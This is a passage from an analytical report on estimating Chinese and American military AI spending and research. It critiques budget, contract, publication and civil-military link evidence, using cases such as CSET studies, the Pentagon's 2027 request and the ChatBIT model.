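That figure is the top of their range. The bottom is $0.3 billion, and they attached "very low certainty" to both. They estimated $2.0–8.4 billion for civilian and military research together, and asked readers to treat that range only as a rough order of magnitude. They concluded that China was probably spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research and almost certainly not tens of billions.

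The Science & Technology Policy Institute's figures suggest that even the civilian estimate may be too high. Acharya and Arnold found that AI made up 3–13% of the money in the main applied programme, but the institute found 0.7%. If that share held across the whole budget for applied research and development, AI spending would be less than $0.4 billion, compared with CSET's estimate of $1.6–5.4 billion. The institute concluded that nobody could credibly estimate China's wider civilian spending on AI research. That is probably too pessimistic about orders of magnitude, since both teams' results contradict the claims of tens of billions, but it is a good reason not to rely on any exact figure.

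### *Harnessed Lightning* and its floor

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, worked from contracts. They collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were classified, 14,024 as confidential and 2,270 as secret. The public notices included 18,354 contract awards.

The researchers searched the titles of these awards for 14 broad terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education. The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of public awards.

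They then turned this percentage into money. The PLA had spent 41% of its budget on equipment in 2017, the last year with data. Applied to the official 2021 budget of $209 billion, that share gave about $86 billion:

$86 billion × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion a year

Fedasiuk and colleagues called this a minimum and judged that the PLA probably spent more. They also described the PLA's AI spending as roughly equal to the American military's.

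The calculation treats a share of the *number* of contracts as a share of their *value*. The notices gave prices for 205 of the AI contracts, which averaged about $240,000 and totalled $49 million. (A note in the study gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is evidently ten times too large.) If the other 138 cost the same on average, all 343 were worth about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year, which is one-thirteenth of the published lower bound.

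The calculation implicitly assumes that the average AI contract is worth $3.1 million, since eight months of an $86 billion budget is about $57 billion, divided among 18,354 awards. That average is higher than the largest AI contract with a known price, which was worth $3 million. The awards from 2023 and 2024 that CSET later collected averaged only about $250,000.

The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the public contracts. Most of the rest came from state-owned arms companies and their subsidiaries, and the contracts as a whole covered items as ordinary as ball bearings and toilet seats. When a company buys bearings for an aircraft and then sells the aircraft to the air force, the same money passes through two contracts. About 5% of the service branches' own contracts were for AI, and using that share instead of 1.9% in the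 same multiplication gives $4.3 billion.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Fedasiuk and colleagues point out that the most expensive AI projects are probably classified, and that spending on an emerging technology often appears under research instead of purchases. In the eight months, the air force awarded only ten public AI contracts and the Rocket Force only four. Fedasiuk and colleagues infer that the air force was less interested in buying AI than the army or navy, but greater secrecy would explain its low number just as well.

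The closest figure in this study to a minimum for true spending is the $49 million in known prices, provided that the contracts were for AI and the buyers paid. The $1.6 billion is a projection that could be much too high or much too low. The PLA may well have spent more than $1.6 billion in 2020, but these contracts do not show that it did.

The floor and the earlier ceiling also measure different things. The floor is for equipment in 2020 and the ceiling is for research in 2018, so if both were correct, an analyst estimating total spending would have to add them. Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless combined them into a range. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* then reported Chinese military spending on AI as "between US$1.6 billion and $2.7 billion each year", which sounds far more precise than either study was.

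### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026

The American record is much more detailed, but its largest figures are requests. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) seeks $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy":

| Item | Request | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Unmanned systems ($16.9 billion), defences against them ($14.4 billion), logistics ($13.5 billion), software that lets them work together ($4.5 billion), staff and training ($4.3 billion) |
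| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Government-owned computing centres, some contractor-run capacity, portable computing units |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI "pace-setting" projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The total varies widely depending on which items in this table are counted. The last two items and the software for autonomous systems come to $7.4 billion. Adding the computing centres raises the total to $53.4 billion, and adding the drones, logistics and the rest raises it to $102.5 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also lists $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including a refuelling drone. Counting those would bring the total to $123.1 billion.

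Reading only one budget volume leads to an underestimate. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* relied on the procurement volume, which contained less than a tenth of the $46 billion.

The most dramatic growth figure is also misleading. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works with drone companies and tests their systems, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). But the Pentagon was already buying drones through other offices. For 2026 it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The two comparable figures for 2027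 total $74.2 billion, about 4.5 times as much, though the categories may not match exactly. The Pentagon also calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment", so not all of it would be spending for 2027.

All of the $102.5 billion depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Congress had not passed the package by mid-November. The House had adopted a framework with $60 billion for defence, while the White House wanted $350 billion (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). A week later the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the full sum was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

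The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the regular spending bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. If that bill becomes law and no reconciliation money follows, anyone who quoted the April request as spending will have overstated the group's budget more than tenfold.

The request is weaker evidence of mobilisation than its size suggests. It would have raised the whole defence budget by about 42%, with large increases for ships and aircraft too, so the Pentagon did not propose to fund AI and drones mainly by taking money from other weapons. The Pentagon came closer to doing so in June, when it was willing to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect spending on drones if Congress refused the money (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Such cuts would be good evidence of mobilisation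 for military autonomy, but the Senate bill pays for 25 additional F-35 fighters.

### Recent figures for China

Recent figures for China are rougher. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) that year, with up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) coming from the government and about $24 billion from large internet companies. Capital spending covers buildings, chips and other equipment but leaves out most research grants and salaries, so the forecast is compatible with CSET's finding that China did not spend tens of billions on AI research in 2018. But it is a forecast, and the government's part depends heavily on how one classifies state-owned companies that build data centres.

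China also set up a national AI investment fund in January 2025, with about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) to invest over several years. If it invested as fast as the national chip fund once did, it would spend about $1.6 billion a year.

These sums are good evidence of substantial state support, but neither shows what funding other programmes lost or includes the PLA's spending on AI. The CSET estimates, though old, are still the usual starting point for PLA spending on AI.

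### Who spends more

The answer changes with the definition, even when the underlying estimates stay the same:

| What is compared | China | United States | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI research, civilian and military | $2.0–8.4 billion (2018) | About $5 billion (planned for fiscal 2020) | Unclear |
| Military AI, with autonomy counted only for China | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion (2020) | China |
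| Military AI and autonomy, counted for both | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion (2020) | Probably the United States |
| The same, adjusted for purchasing power | $2.6–4.4 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion (2020) | About equal |
| Government capital spending on AI | Up to $56 billion (2025 forecast) | $46 billion (military request for 2027) | China |
| Total capital spending on AI | $84–98 billion (2025 forecast) | $650 billion (four companies, announced for 2026) | United States |

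The second and third rows use the same Chinese figure, which includes autonomous systems. China leads only if the analyst leaves those systems out of the American total. The range also has the faults described above, so either country's real lead could be much larger or smaller.

The fourth row adjusts for the fact that many things cost less in China. Fedasiuk and colleagues state that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar. This seems to misread the OECD's figure, which means that about 4.2 yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. Since a dollar exchanged for about 6.9 yuan, the right multiplier is 6.9 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.6. Even that is too high for imported chips, which cost about the same everywhere, but it is more suitable for engineers' salaries.

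The last two rows matter most for the argument about mobilisation. The United States spends far more on AI in total than China does, but most of the money is private. The Chinese government appears to direct a larger share of a smaller total. That fits China's reputation for heavy industrial policy, but we would expect it under state support as well as under mobilisation. A better test would follow one country over several years, using the same definition throughout.

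### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Foreign governments have overreacted to announced AI budgets before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason logically, converse with people and translate languages. Western accounts put the budget as high as $850 million, apparently including money the ministry hoped companies would add. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might dominate the computer industry.

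The project eventually spent a little over 50 billion yen. At 1992 exchange rates that was about $400 million, roughly half the sum that had alarmed foreigners. At 1982 rates it was about $200 million, because the yen nearly doubled against the dollar in between. The project's researchers built working parallel computers for logical reasoning, but they did not meet its goals for conversation and translation, and companies found little use for the machines.

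Other countries spent more in response than Japan spent on the project. Britain launched the Alvey Programme, worth £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. The European Community began a research programme, ESPRIT. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion in a decade, more than twice the Japanese total even at the 1992 exchange rate.

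Japan was one of several reasons for these programmes. DARPA wanted driverless military vehicles and computer assistants for pilots, and European governments also worried about American companies such as IBM. But supporters of each programme used the Japanese plan to argue for money. They could have checked the plan against Japan's annual budgets, which recorded what the government was actually providing.

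## Using research papers, patents and researchers' movements

Governments that fund AI research mostly pay scientists, and most scientists publish, so outsiders can learn about the work from papers even when they cannot see its budget. A paper lists its authors and their employers, and often the grant that funded it, so readers can see who is working on a topic and with whom. Outsiders cannot tell from a paper whether soldiers use the result or how large the overall effort is, and people on secret projects publish little or nothing.

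Patents show which designs an organisation thinks worth protecting. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application from December 2024 by a state-owned Chinese defence institute. The institute proposed training a language model on material including reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite data. The application proves that somebody had the idea, but not that the institute had the data or built the model. Haver warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how well the tools work. Patent totals are an even poorer guide, because Chinese local governments long paid people to file applications and China does not publish its secret defence patents.

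### Counting papers

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the Chinese military is doing more AI research than before. A sound count takes five steps:

1. Build a query from Chinese and English terms, and test it on papers already known to be relevant.
2. Clean the affiliations, so that each institution has one name.
3. Decide how to count shared papers. Whole counting gives every institution on a paper one full credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them.
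4. Normalise, which means comparing the count with the growth of the whole field.
5. Read a sample of the papers, to see whether they are about what the query was meant to find.

Small choices in the query can shape the findings. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of Chinese defence journals, paired search words for AI with words for weapons, deterrence and strategic stability. Most of the writers it cites worry that AI could upset strategic stability, which is not surprising when "strategic stability" was a search term. The search also left out the PLA's own word, "intelligentization". The appendix repeats the Chinese for "deterrence" where it should give the Chinese for "nuclear weapons". This error probably excluded few papers, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon", which Bresnick did search for.

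Cleaning the data is difficult because the same institution can appear under different names. The two CSET studies of Chinese papers give different Chinese names for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The PLA has also split its Strategic Support Force into three new forces, so a search under the old name would show its research collapsing even if the work continued. Personal names are even harder to match, because many Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet and some journals shorten given names to initials. One CSET study could not match 30% of the first authors in English-language publications to their Chinese names.

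The fourth step can reverse a conclusion, as these invented figures show:

| | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers with a military author | 200 | 400 | Doubled |
| All Chinese AI papers | 10,000 | 30,000 | Tripled |
| Military share of AI papers | 2.0% | 1.3% | Fell by a third |
| All papers with a military author | 4,000 | 4,400 | Rose by a tenth |
| AI's share of military papers | 5.0% | 9.1% | Nearly doubled |

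The military's share of Chinese AI research fell from 2% (200 of 10,000) to about 1.3% (400 of 30,000), even though military AI research doubled, because the rest of the field grew faster. It would be wrong to conclude from the doubling that the armed forces were taking over Chinese AI research.

The last two rows instead show that AI is crowding out other subjects within military research. Mobilisation would produce that shift, but so would fashion, since scientists everywhere have moved into AI. The analyst could check by comparing the military figure with one for a similar group, such as civilian engineering institutes. If AI's share of their papers also nearly doubled, the general trend would be enough to explain the military figure.

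### CSET's search for general AI

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) tested Chinese scientists' claims that they were working towards general AI. William Hannas and three colleagues divided the subject into a dozen topics, including memory, reasoning, robotics and brain-inspired chips. They searched scholarly databases in Chinese and English and picked out the relevant papers with an expert's help. They then searched for other work by the researchers who wrote the best ones. They found 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, with more than 2,000 authors at 370 Chinese institutions.

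They concluded that the claims are "genuine and must be taken seriously". The papers support this conclusion as far as scientists' interests are concerned, but they cannot show how large the effort was compared with anything else. The team deliberately discarded thousands of routine papers and did not run the same search for another country. American universities also work on all twelve topics, so an American search would surely have produced a long list too.

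Some of the study's confirmation is circular. The team found that 17 of the 20 organisations it had named in 2022 appeared in the new collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each against 3.9 for all Chinese institutions, and took this as support for its earlier choices. But it had searched for papers by scientists its earlier research had identified, and on the websites of AI institutes, so organisations it already knew about were bound to be well represented.

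The figure of 370 institutions, which Reuters later repeated, also makes the research look more widespread than it is. At an average of 3.9 papers each, the 370 institutions have about 1,440 paper credits in total. The twelve most prolific hold 883 of these, so the other 358 average fewer than two papers each.

Those 1,440 credits come from only 850 papers, so the average paper counts about 1.7 times. This undermines the study's best-known percentage. It states that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70% of the collection, but 587 is the sum of their separate totals:

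153 + 152 + 139 + 104 + 39 = 587

A paper written jointly by researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua University counts twice in that sum. Two of the five institutions are the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the academy's university, which trains the institute's graduate students, so their papers must overlap a great deal. If all 104 of the university's papers also named the institute, the five would have at most 483 papers, or 57%. Their 587 credits are about 41% of all institutional credits. Beijing is still the main centre, but by a smaller margin than the study suggests.

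Large language models, which turned out to be the most productive approach, were also "not a specific focus" of the search, and none of the twelve leading institutions is a company. A reader who relied on this collection in 2023 would have had little reason to expect DeepSeek. The study does say that modelling human cognition might not be the quickest path to AGI.

Its best evidence about the state comes from outside the papers. In October 2022 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence became the host of the country's only national key laboratory for general AI. A national title is better evidence of central government support than articles are, however many there are.

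### When Chinese defence writers complain

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare published from 2020 to 2022, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence-industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest came from ministries or other companies, or gave no affiliation.

Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. They complained about data, sensors, communications, technical standards and testing. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training weapons, and its exercises are a poor substitute. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper and is rarely digitised. Others doubted that commanders would trust systems whose decisions nobody could explain.

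Such complaints may be requests for money rather than candid assessments. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance, for example, wrote in an article that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that American restrictions would make it "impossible" to obtain the latest technology. He then called for an industrial policy that would fund companies in his field. He may well be right about the sensors, but he would have had reason to write the same article even if they had been nearly as good as foreign ones.

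The Dalian complaint is more credible because it is specific, it embarrasses the authors' own service, and they would not obviously profit from better record-keeping. Analysts can test other complaints by asking who would gain from the proposed remedy and whether people with opposing interests describe the same problem. They can also check later purchases. If naval units went on to buy scanning and data-labelling services, the Dalian complaint was probably sincere.

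Censorship, by contrast, probably keeps some of the officers' doubts out of the journals, because those who criticise the PLA risk their careers. Bresnick therefore counted recommendations as signs of weakness, even when the author admitted none. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it overstates the pessimism in the texts, because people also recommend improvements to things that work well.

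American officials, meanwhile, worry that China is ahead. Experts in each country can hardly both be right that the other leads overall, but the claim helps justify a bigger budget in both. The articles are therefore most useful for showing what Chinese specialists find difficult, and much less useful for measuring the gap between the two armed forces. They are also almost no help in judging mobilisation, because a government might leave these problems alone or mobilise in response to them.

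In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) updated the earlier findings for the RAND Corporation, using more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers and public statements by senior officers. They find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise major challenges in bringing AI into their forces, so the concerns have evidently lasted. But an article by a researcher is weak evidence of what a decision-maker thinks. Bresnick was more careful on this point and made no claim about how much influence the authors had.

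### The Llama episode

A single journal article became international news in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted a language model that the American company Meta had released to the public (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*). Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company can do little to enforce them once people have downloaded the model.

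Zhang Huaping and colleagues published the article in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology* in 2024. They took LLaMA-13B, a small Meta model from early 2023, and trained it further on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects collected online. They named the result ChatBIT and meant it to answer questions from open sources. On four standard measures, ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had built on the same model.

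Those measures, called BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues tends to use the expected military phrases, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The scores do not show that ChatBIT's facts were more reliable. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments used to train most models.

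Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the model its name, and one at Minzu University. Only two worked for the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The academy gets one paper in a whole count and a third of a paper in a fractional count. Beijing's municipal science foundation funded the work. This looks like a modest university project with military partners.

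The claims became stronger as others repeated them. Vicuna's developers had reported that it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, as judged by the stronger model GPT-4. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, mistaking the judge for the standard of comparison. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* then applied the 90% figure to ChatBIT itself. Reuters had noted that the researchers did not say whether the model had been put into service, but four days later the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) stated that the PLA had "deployed" it. The same piece made a more important point correctly, that LLaMA-13B was not very powerful and Chinese companies already had better models of their own.

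Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, called ChatBIT "powerful", partly because it had correctly described an American army laboratory when Vicuna had not. This was a single example chosen by the model's makers, so it proves very little. Reuters had also quoted Cheung as an expert, so its account and Cheung's are not fully independent.

Cheung's other evidence shows that several organisations tried Llama 2 for military work, which is a stronger sign of military interest than one paper could be. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that it raised their jamming program's score by about 25–31% in simulation. Staff at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using it to control simulated troops. Like the work in the first paper, these projects were experiments.

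Later evidence confirmed the interest but made ChatBIT irrelevant. By June 2025 Haver had found patents, purchases and a contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence tool based on DeepSeek. Haver judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly that year, but that the extent and usefulness of such tools remained unclear. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters saw only one tender that named Alibaba's Qwen, compared with a dozen for DeepSeek. In July RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, was still writing of ChatBIT's "potential impact on global and regional security".

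An analyst reading the original article in 2024 could fairly have concluded that some PLA researchers wanted language models for intelligence work and would use foreign ones if they could. That turned out to be correct. The errors came from treating a trial as a working system. Most readers could have avoided them by reading the abstract, which is also in English.

### What silence can mean

A lack of papers can itself be evidence. In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by anything. They announced this in an American journal, *Physical Review*, and nobody abroad seemed to react. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, looked for responses in the university library there and found none. The recent foreign journals contained almost nothing on nuclear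 fission, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped writing about it. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

He was right, and his reasoning was good. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the silence was a sharp break. It covered a whole subject and its best-known scientists. No company was selling products based on fission, so trade secrets could not explain the silence.

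But even this inference had limits. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, through a voluntary arrangement with the journals, when their government was still spending only modest sums on uranium. A reader who noticed the gap that year and inferred a huge project would have been wrong. The lack of response to Flerov's own discovery may have been ordinary neglect. Soviet leaders also did not depend on his letter, because their spies in Britain had been reporting on bomb research since 1941.

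A lack of publications is much harder to interpret in AI because firms have commercial reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition as well as safety. The American government had not ordered this. Chinese companies have often been more open, and DeepSeek has published its methods in some detail. If it stopped, the obvious explanation would be competition. A company that had obtained restricted American chips would also have a reason not to describe its equipment.

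Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret state project would make a field's leaders stop publishing 90% of the time. If they would stop only 5% of the time without such a project, as might have been true of fission, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. If commercial secrecy would make AI companies stop publishing 60% of the time anyway, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which should barely change anyone's mind about whether a project exists.

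The ratio rises again when the people who stop publishing have no commercial reason for secrecy. University professors and staff at state institutes win promotion by publishing, so it would be suspicious if many of them in one subfield stopped in the same year. An analyst would first have to check that the journals were still accessible from abroad and find out how many such people stop publishing in a normal year.

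Analysts can also check where researchers who have stopped publishing now work. During the Second World War Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British bomb project, checked the lists of university physics lectures that a German journal printed each term. Most German physicists were still at their usual universities, teaching their usual courses, and Peierls correctly took this as a sign that Germany had no crash programme. Course lists, conference programmes and the names of doctoral supervisors would allow a similar check on Chinese AI researchers today.

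### Following the researchers

Changes of affiliation can reveal a new institute's ambitions before it has produced much. Zhu Songchun ran a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for 18 years before becoming director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Yang Yaodong, who had worked for Huawei in Britain and taught at King's College London, also joined the institute. Neither move shows that the state gave any orders, since scientists often move for money, colleagues and a laboratory of their own, which ordinary state support would offer.

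Papers are a slow and imprecise record of researchers' moves, because they may appear a year or more after the work and many authors list two employers. In the CSET collection, UCLA appears 28 times among the listed affiliations, far more than any other foreign institution, largely because of Zhu's influence there. A count of partner institutions would make American collaboration look broad, although much of it came through Zhu's network.

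Job adverts are more timely. CSET used a 2023 recruitment notice from a Peking University institute in Wuhan as evidence that Zhu was also its chief scientist and led a team working on general AI in the region. An advert can reveal an employer's location, the skills it lacks and whether it requires security checks. But, like a request for proposal, it shows only what the employer wants. Employers also leave adverts up to look as if they are growing. An advert is stronger evidence if names then appear on the staff page.

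The most important recent evidence about researchers' movements concerns restrictions on their travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to leave the country. Business Today (2026), drawing on the same Bloomberg reporting, added that officials chose people by their relevance to national technology priorities rather than by job title alone. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) and Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) repeated the story without independently confirming it. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) said it could not immediately verify the report.

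The government itself provided firmer evidence on 15 September, when new State Council rules took effect. They allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology-export regulations and may endanger "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that such terms are vague, and that outsiders will learn how officials use the rules only from actual cases (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Two weeks later the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk summarised a further Bloomberg report, again based on unnamed sources, that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children now needed approval even for short trips. The measures were not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether they covered the families of everyone on the list.

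China has long restricted travel by executives of state companies and by scientists in sensitive fields. Extending the controls to private firms is new and compulsory, so it deserves more weight than a speech or a subsidy. It fits mobilisation somewhat better than it fits ordinary support. But the controls keep researchers in the country without changing what they work on. A government that only feared losing staff and secrets to American rivals would do the same, and China and the United States have accused each other of stealing AI technology. Orders moving DeepSeek's engineers to a state laboratory would be much stronger evidence of mobilisation.

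The controls also make other evidence harder to interpret. A Chinese researcher who misses a foreign conference may have joined a secret project, or may just be waiting for permission to travel.

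## Tracing links between civilian bodies and the military

A company that works for an army usually leaves a paper trail, because somebody has to approve it, pay it or give it orders. This makes it easier to trace than a researcher who stops publishing. Writers who say that a firm or university has "ties to the PLA" may mean any of the links below, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Link | Documents that prove it | What they leave open |
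|---|---|---|
| Attendance at a defence fair | Exhibitor list, catalogue, photographs | Whether anyone bought anything |
| Supplier licence | Official register, share prospectus | Whether the firm has used it |
| One contract | Award notice with the firm's full legal name | Whether the firm delivered, and whether it would do so again |
| Repeat contracts | Award notices from several dates, annual reports | How much the firm depends on military sales |
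| Joint laboratory | Signed agreement, staff lists, joint papers | What the staff work on, or whether the laboratory exists only on paper |
| State-assigned work | Ministry document that names the firm and the task | Whether the firm could have declined |
| Compulsion by law | An order to the firm, a penalty, a court record | Whether other firms face the same treatment |

An analyst can give each organisation the highest grade that a dated document proves, and treat that grade as a minimum. The order of the grades is only a rough guide to importance, since a joint laboratory for ship paint may matter less to the PLA than a single contract for targeting software. The analyst therefore also needs to record the subject of the work separately.

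Chinese companies need a licence to develop or make certain weapons, and the PLA keeps a register of approved suppliers. Approval shows that officials have checked a firm, but firms have reasons to seek it besides military work. According to McFaul and colleagues, registered suppliers receive government subsidies and improve their reputation.

A law that gives a state power over companies does not prove that the state has used it, though writers often cite such laws as proof of compulsion. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilisation. Both laws cover every company in the country, so they don't show which ones have links to the military. Only an order to a particular firm would prove that the state had used these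 powers.

Analysts can also easily attach a genuine document to the wrong organisation. CSET looked for related companies by checking whether their Chinese names began with the same four characters. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but the first two characters are often just the name of a city. The Chinese names of Beijing Magicode, a simulation company with three contracts in the data, and a software subsidiary of the state missile maker CASC both begin with 北京神舟 ("Beijing Shenzhou"). Company registration numbers are a safer way to match records.

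### iFlytek Digital

iFlytek Digital (合肥讯飞数码科技有限公司) won 20 AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a speech processing and translation system and another for a decision-support system. The notices prove repeat contracts, which are the fourth of the seven grades.

iFlytek Digital used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a leading speech-recognition firm. iFlytek helped to develop China's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. The United States put it on the Entity List in late 2019. In 2021, according to reports that McFaul and colleagues cite, iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. iFlytek may have wanted to distance itself from military work after the sanctions, but the known facts also fit a management buyout for ordinary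 commercial reasons.

What kind of company iFlytek Digital is depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it report state ownership? (CSET's main text) | Nontraditional vendor |
| Does it report that a state firm or research institution oversees it or is affiliated with it? (CSET's appendix) | Nontraditional vendor |
| Who ultimately owns it? | A private company owned by iFlytek executives |
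| Which business group does it belong to in practice? | iFlytek, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Does it usually work for the military? | An established military supplier |

The two CSET wordings give the same result here but can differ. A university spin-off that advertises its connection to the university but reports no state ownership is a nontraditional vendor under the first wording but not the second. The last rule is closest to the term's original meaning. McFaul and colleagues took "nontraditional vendor" from an American advisory board, which used it for organisations that do not typically work in defence, and a company with 20 military contracts in two years hardly fits that description.

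Sichuan Tengden, the drone maker mentioned earlier, is another doubtful case. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon invested heavily in it. A rule that counted government investors would classify it as state-linked.

The study's main finding would change if enough of the firms it counts as nontraditional vendors were really state-owned. Moving 177 of that group's 764 contracts (23%) to the state-owned group would leave each with 587. McFaul and colleagues suspect hidden ties to the state, which make some misclassifications likely, although a tie is often much less than ownership.

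iFlytek Digital is not part of a directed programme under any of the rules. Its former parent, iFlytek, did receive state-assigned work in 2017, when the science ministry chose it to lead a national platform for speech AI. But that work was civilian, and the ministry did not assign it to iFlytek Digital.

### The universities tracker

Outsiders tracing universities' links to the military can start with the *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a database with 186 entries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched it in 2019 with money from the US State Department. It covers civilian universities, PLA academies, police and intelligence institutions, and 12 state-owned defence groups.

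Most entries have a risk rating of low, medium, high or very high. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) explains that researchers score each institution on factors such as its defence laboratories, defence research topics, partnerships with arms companies, supervising agency and any known espionage. They intend the rating to show how likely a foreign partner's work is to end up helping the Chinese military or serving the state's other strategic goals.

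Some of these factors are strong links. The Strategist's *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities* reports that the original researchers found nearly 200 defence laboratories at civilian universities, and 400 research fields there that the government had designated as having "defence characteristics". But a rating combines many kinds of link and sometimes includes other concerns. ASPI rates Shanghai University high partly because of its connection to China's territorial claims at sea. The number of institutions in the top category can also mislead. Times Higher Education reported that 52 of the 92 in the first edition belonged to the PLA itself.

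The procurement data provides a partial test of the tracker's ratings. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI-related military contracts, 29 were rated high or very high. Of the other 22 (43%), 14 were rated medium or low and eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won three, including one for a prototype to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

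This test shows that a low rating does not rule out military work, but it cannot show how well a high rating predicts such work, because McFaul and colleagues started from the winners. Measuring that would require counting how many of all the highly rated universities won nothing. The comparison also used ratings from before ASPI revised them in September 2025.

ASPI cautions that the tracker is not a blacklist and that institutions outside it may still be risky. The tracker leaves out private companies, so iFlytek Digital does not appear, and it gives no rating to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the most frequent winner in the CSET data. Some universities and agencies deleted webpages that the first edition had cited. ASPI kept the dead links because a few are the last public trace of facts such as a university's security clearance.

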